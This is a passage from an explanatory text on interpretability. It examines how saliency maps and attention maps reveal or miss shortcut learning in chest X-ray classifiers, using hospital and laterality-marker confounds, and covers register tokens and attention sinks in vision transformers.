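The network trained on both sources looks excellent until it reaches Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images, so recognising the hospital is a great help in predicting the label. Ranking the images by hospital alone, without looking at the lungs, gives an AUROC of 0.861 on the combined test set. When the researchers tested the combined network on each hospital separately, it reached only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. (The Indiana figure is less certain than the others because that dataset had only 39 cases of pneumonia. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885.)

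A separate network could identify the hospital from the X-ray more than 99.9% of the time for both the NIH and Mount Sinai. Zech and colleagues made 7 × 7 activation maps for this network, partly to illustrate the influence of laterality markers, the letters that indicate the patient's left or right side. Because the maps come from the network that identifies hospitals, they don't show what the pneumonia network used. So many regions contributed to identifying the hospital that the researchers subtracted the average value from each map to highlight the most influential ones. Subtracting a constant can make a map look more concentrated than it is, as we saw with min-max scaling.

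The best evidence of reliance came from changing the training data. The researchers assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of each group overall. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the network's performance in Indiana was consistent with its performance on new images from the two training hospitals. When the rates differed about tenfold, performance on new images from the training hospitals improved, but the improvement did not carry over to Indiana. This shows that such networks learn to use the hospital when it predicts the disease, but not which pixels they use to recognise the hospital.

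### Markers and shoulders in COVID-19 X-rays

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, tested particular regions directly. Early in the pandemic, several groups had trained COVID-19 detectors on positive images from one source and negatives from another, so a model could classify the images perfectly using any consistent difference between the sources. DeGrave and colleagues reproduced this design with 408 positive images, many of them cropped from scientific publications, and about 112,000 negative images from the NIH. Their networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on images from Spain.

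The researchers computed saliency maps with expected gradients. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted laterality markers and, in some images, the bottom corners or the diaphragm. The researchers then edited images to test two of the suspected shortcuts. They swapped the markers of a positive and a negative image, and in another negative image they moved the shoulders up to the top corners, where shoulders tend to appear in positive images. As a control, they repeated the edits with 1,000 random patches of the same size. The last column of the table follows from the p-values they report.

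| Edit | Change in the log odds of COVID-19 | Random patches with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|
| Positive image receives the negative image's marker | −5.63 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Negative image receives the positive image's marker | +13.85 | 4 of 1,000 |
| Negative image's shoulders moved to the top corners | +6.57 | 4 of 1,000 |

A change of +13.85 multiplies the odds of COVID-19 by about a million, and one of −5.63 divides them by about 280. The edits show that the network's output for these images depended on the markers and on the position of the shoulders, but not how much of its overall accuracy came from either.

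The maps were useful here for choosing what to edit. But DeGrave and colleagues go too far in saying that methods such as expected gradients are guaranteed to give importance to important pixels. In the max(x₁, x₂) example, integrated gradients gave no importance to a pixel that could almost completely replace the highlighted one.

A drop in accuracy at another hospital is a warning sign, but a model can be unsound even if its accuracy holds. DeGrave and colleagues found that patient position differed between positive and negative images in the Spanish data too, so a network that relies on position could pass a test on that data without recognising the disease.

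Some shortcuts can't appear as a few bright pixels. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tries to separate COVID-19 images from the rest using networks that can each detect only one kind of shortcut. If such a network does better than chance, the dataset contains that shortcut. The study found that differences in sharpness and contrast could be used to predict the label in COVIDx, a popular public dataset, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Sharpness is a property of the whole image, so even a perfect saliency map of a model that used it could be diffuse.

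Developers can also remove a suspected shortcut before testing. *Deep learning models for radiography body-part classification and chest radiograph projection/orientation classification* describes external tests on X-rays with a 48-pixel black border on all four sides to remove the side markers. Good accuracy on such images can't depend on those markers. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that collecting more images doesn't necessarily help.

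### How well maps locate disease

If a model recognises a disease by its visible signs, one might expect a good saliency map to highlight roughly the area a radiologist would outline. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) tested this for seven saliency methods and ten findings, such as an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, or a medical device. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others drew their own as a human benchmark.

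The study used two measures. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the area that two outlines share by the total area they cover together. The hit rate is the proportion of images in which the map's highest-valued pixel lies inside the reference outline.

Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but its average IoU was 26.6% worse than the radiologists' and its hit rate was 29.4% worse. The gap was largest for lung lesions, where its IoU was 76.2% worse. Grad-CAM beat the radiologists' IoU for two of the ten findings, including consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), where it was 56.1% better. The published version, *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), reports that the gap was largest for findings that were small or had complex shapes.

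These figures don't directly measure whether a map shows what the model relied on. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that when a map misses the disease, it is hard to know whether the method or the model is at fault. For example, the networks detected medical devices very well, with an AUROC of 0.969, but the map's peak was on the device in only 36% of images. Grad-CAM's grid may be too coarse for thin tubes and wires, or the networks may have recognised something that tends to accompany a device. Covering the device and recording the change in score would help to distinguish between these explanations.

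A map can also match the radiologists' outline just because the lungs are large and have a lot of contrast, even if the network used only a laterality marker. More recent medical studies have therefore compared maps with the model's response. In 2026, Poolpol and colleagues did this by removing patches from breast scans, and Angelakis by comparing maps with patch occlusion. Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines is still useful if the aim is to help a doctor find the disease.

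### Attention peaks on empty background

A vision transformer represents each patch of an image as a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, the tokens exchange information by attention. Each token receives a weighted sum of values from all the tokens:

outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ

Here vⱼ is the value of token j, and aᵢⱼ is the attention weight from token i to token j. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. Many vision transformers also have a class token, which doesn't belong to any patch and collects information about the whole image. An attention map usually shows the class token's weights on the patches in the last layer.

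In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that the tokens for some image patches had unusually large norms, meaning that the numbers in them were very large overall. They appeared mainly in background areas with little information, such as a plain wall or sky. The researchers concluded that the network reuses these tokens for internal computations.

*Enhancing Transformer-Based Vision Models* (2025) reports that attention centred on the main object in DINO, an earlier vision transformer, but was scattered in its successor, DINOv2, with some peaks in the background. The patches with large norms (above 150 in DINOv2) closely resembled their neighbours when they entered the network, so overwriting them lost little information. Their tokens were worse than ordinary ones for reconstructing the image, but better in a test of information about the image as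 a whole. This is what one would expect if the network had replaced the patches' local content with global information.

These tests show what information the tokens contain, but not why the peaks form. To find out why, Darcet and colleagues added a few extra tokens, called registers, which don't correspond to any part of the image, and trained the network with them. The large norms disappeared from the image patches and the attention maps became smoother. The network had apparently been storing information in background patches because it had no dedicated place for it.

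A network trained with registers is a different network, so it gives only indirect evidence about the original, like the retrained networks in ROAR. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) identifies the neurons that create the large norms in an existing network and edits their activations to imitate registers. This is more direct evidence of how the peaks arise because the edits are made to the same network that produced them.

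*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) re-examines the question across different architectures. It defines outliers as the 2% of a model's tokens with the largest norms. This cut-off allows comparison between models whose norms have different scales, but it finds outliers in every model, even one with no unusual tokens. The number of outliers alone is therefore not evidence that a model has unusual tokens. To check whether the outliers behave differently from the other tokens, the study plots the similarity of each group separately.

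### Why attention weights are not attributions

An attention weight shows how much of a token's value another token receives, which isn't the same as the first token's effect on the model's score. Suppose the class token gives patch A a weight of 0.9 and patch B a weight of 0.1, and that the values, reduced to single numbers, are 0.1 for A and 5 for B. Patch A then contributes 0.09 and patch B contributes 0.5, so patch A gets 90% of the attention but accounts for about 15% of the result. Later steps in the network can change these contributions.

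A token's location can also be misleading, because by the last layer a token at a patch of sky may contain information from a dog elsewhere in the photograph. If the class token gets the dog's features from that token, the attention map peaks on the sky. Painting over the dog would lower the score, but painting over the sky might leave it unchanged, since the network could store the dog's features at another background patch. In this example, the network relies on the sky's token without relying on the sky's pixels.

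Testing whether the model relies on the pixels at such a peak therefore requires changing them before the image enters the network. Deleting the token late in the network could lower the score by destroying the information it had stored, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the sky was evidence for "dog".

Attention weights also don't depend on the class being explained. If a photograph shows a dog and a cat, the last layer's attention map is the same for both labels and can't show whether a patch raised or lowered either score. Attention rollout lacks this information too unless it includes gradients, and it may retain the background peaks.

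Similar peaks occur in language models. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* describes earlier work which found that these models also create tokens with large norms and give them excessive attention, a pattern known as an "attention sink". Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, usually combine an image transformer with a language transformer, and either part could produce such peaks. A bright background patch in their attention maps is therefore poor evidence that the answer depended on that patch.

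### What published cases leave out

Researchers are more likely to write up a map that helped them find a shortcut than one that didn't. Suppose people inspect maps for 1,000 models, of which 50 rely on a local shortcut. The maps highlight the shortcut in 40 of those 50, but also highlight something suspicious in 190 of the other 950. Only 40 of the 230 suspicious maps, or 17%, then point to a real shortcut. If researchers test all 230 and publish only the confirmed cases, readers will see 40 successes and no false alarms. Kuturin and colleagues provide a useful exception, reporting that no map beat a random one for an AI-image detector.

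Published cases can also make shortcuts look easier to find than they are, because the investigators often knew roughly what to look for. DeGrave and colleagues knew that their positive and negative images came from different sources, and they cite earlier work on text in X-rays. Someone without that knowledge who sees a bright corner on a map may not think of a marker. In Adebayo and colleagues' study, people who had no warning about shortcuts didn't find them from the maps.

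The padding around the aeroplanes is the best counterexample, because the researchers hadn't suspected it and had overlooked it in individual maps. But SpRAy only identified an unusual group of maps. A person still had to recognise what they had in common and change the padding to test whether the model relied on it.
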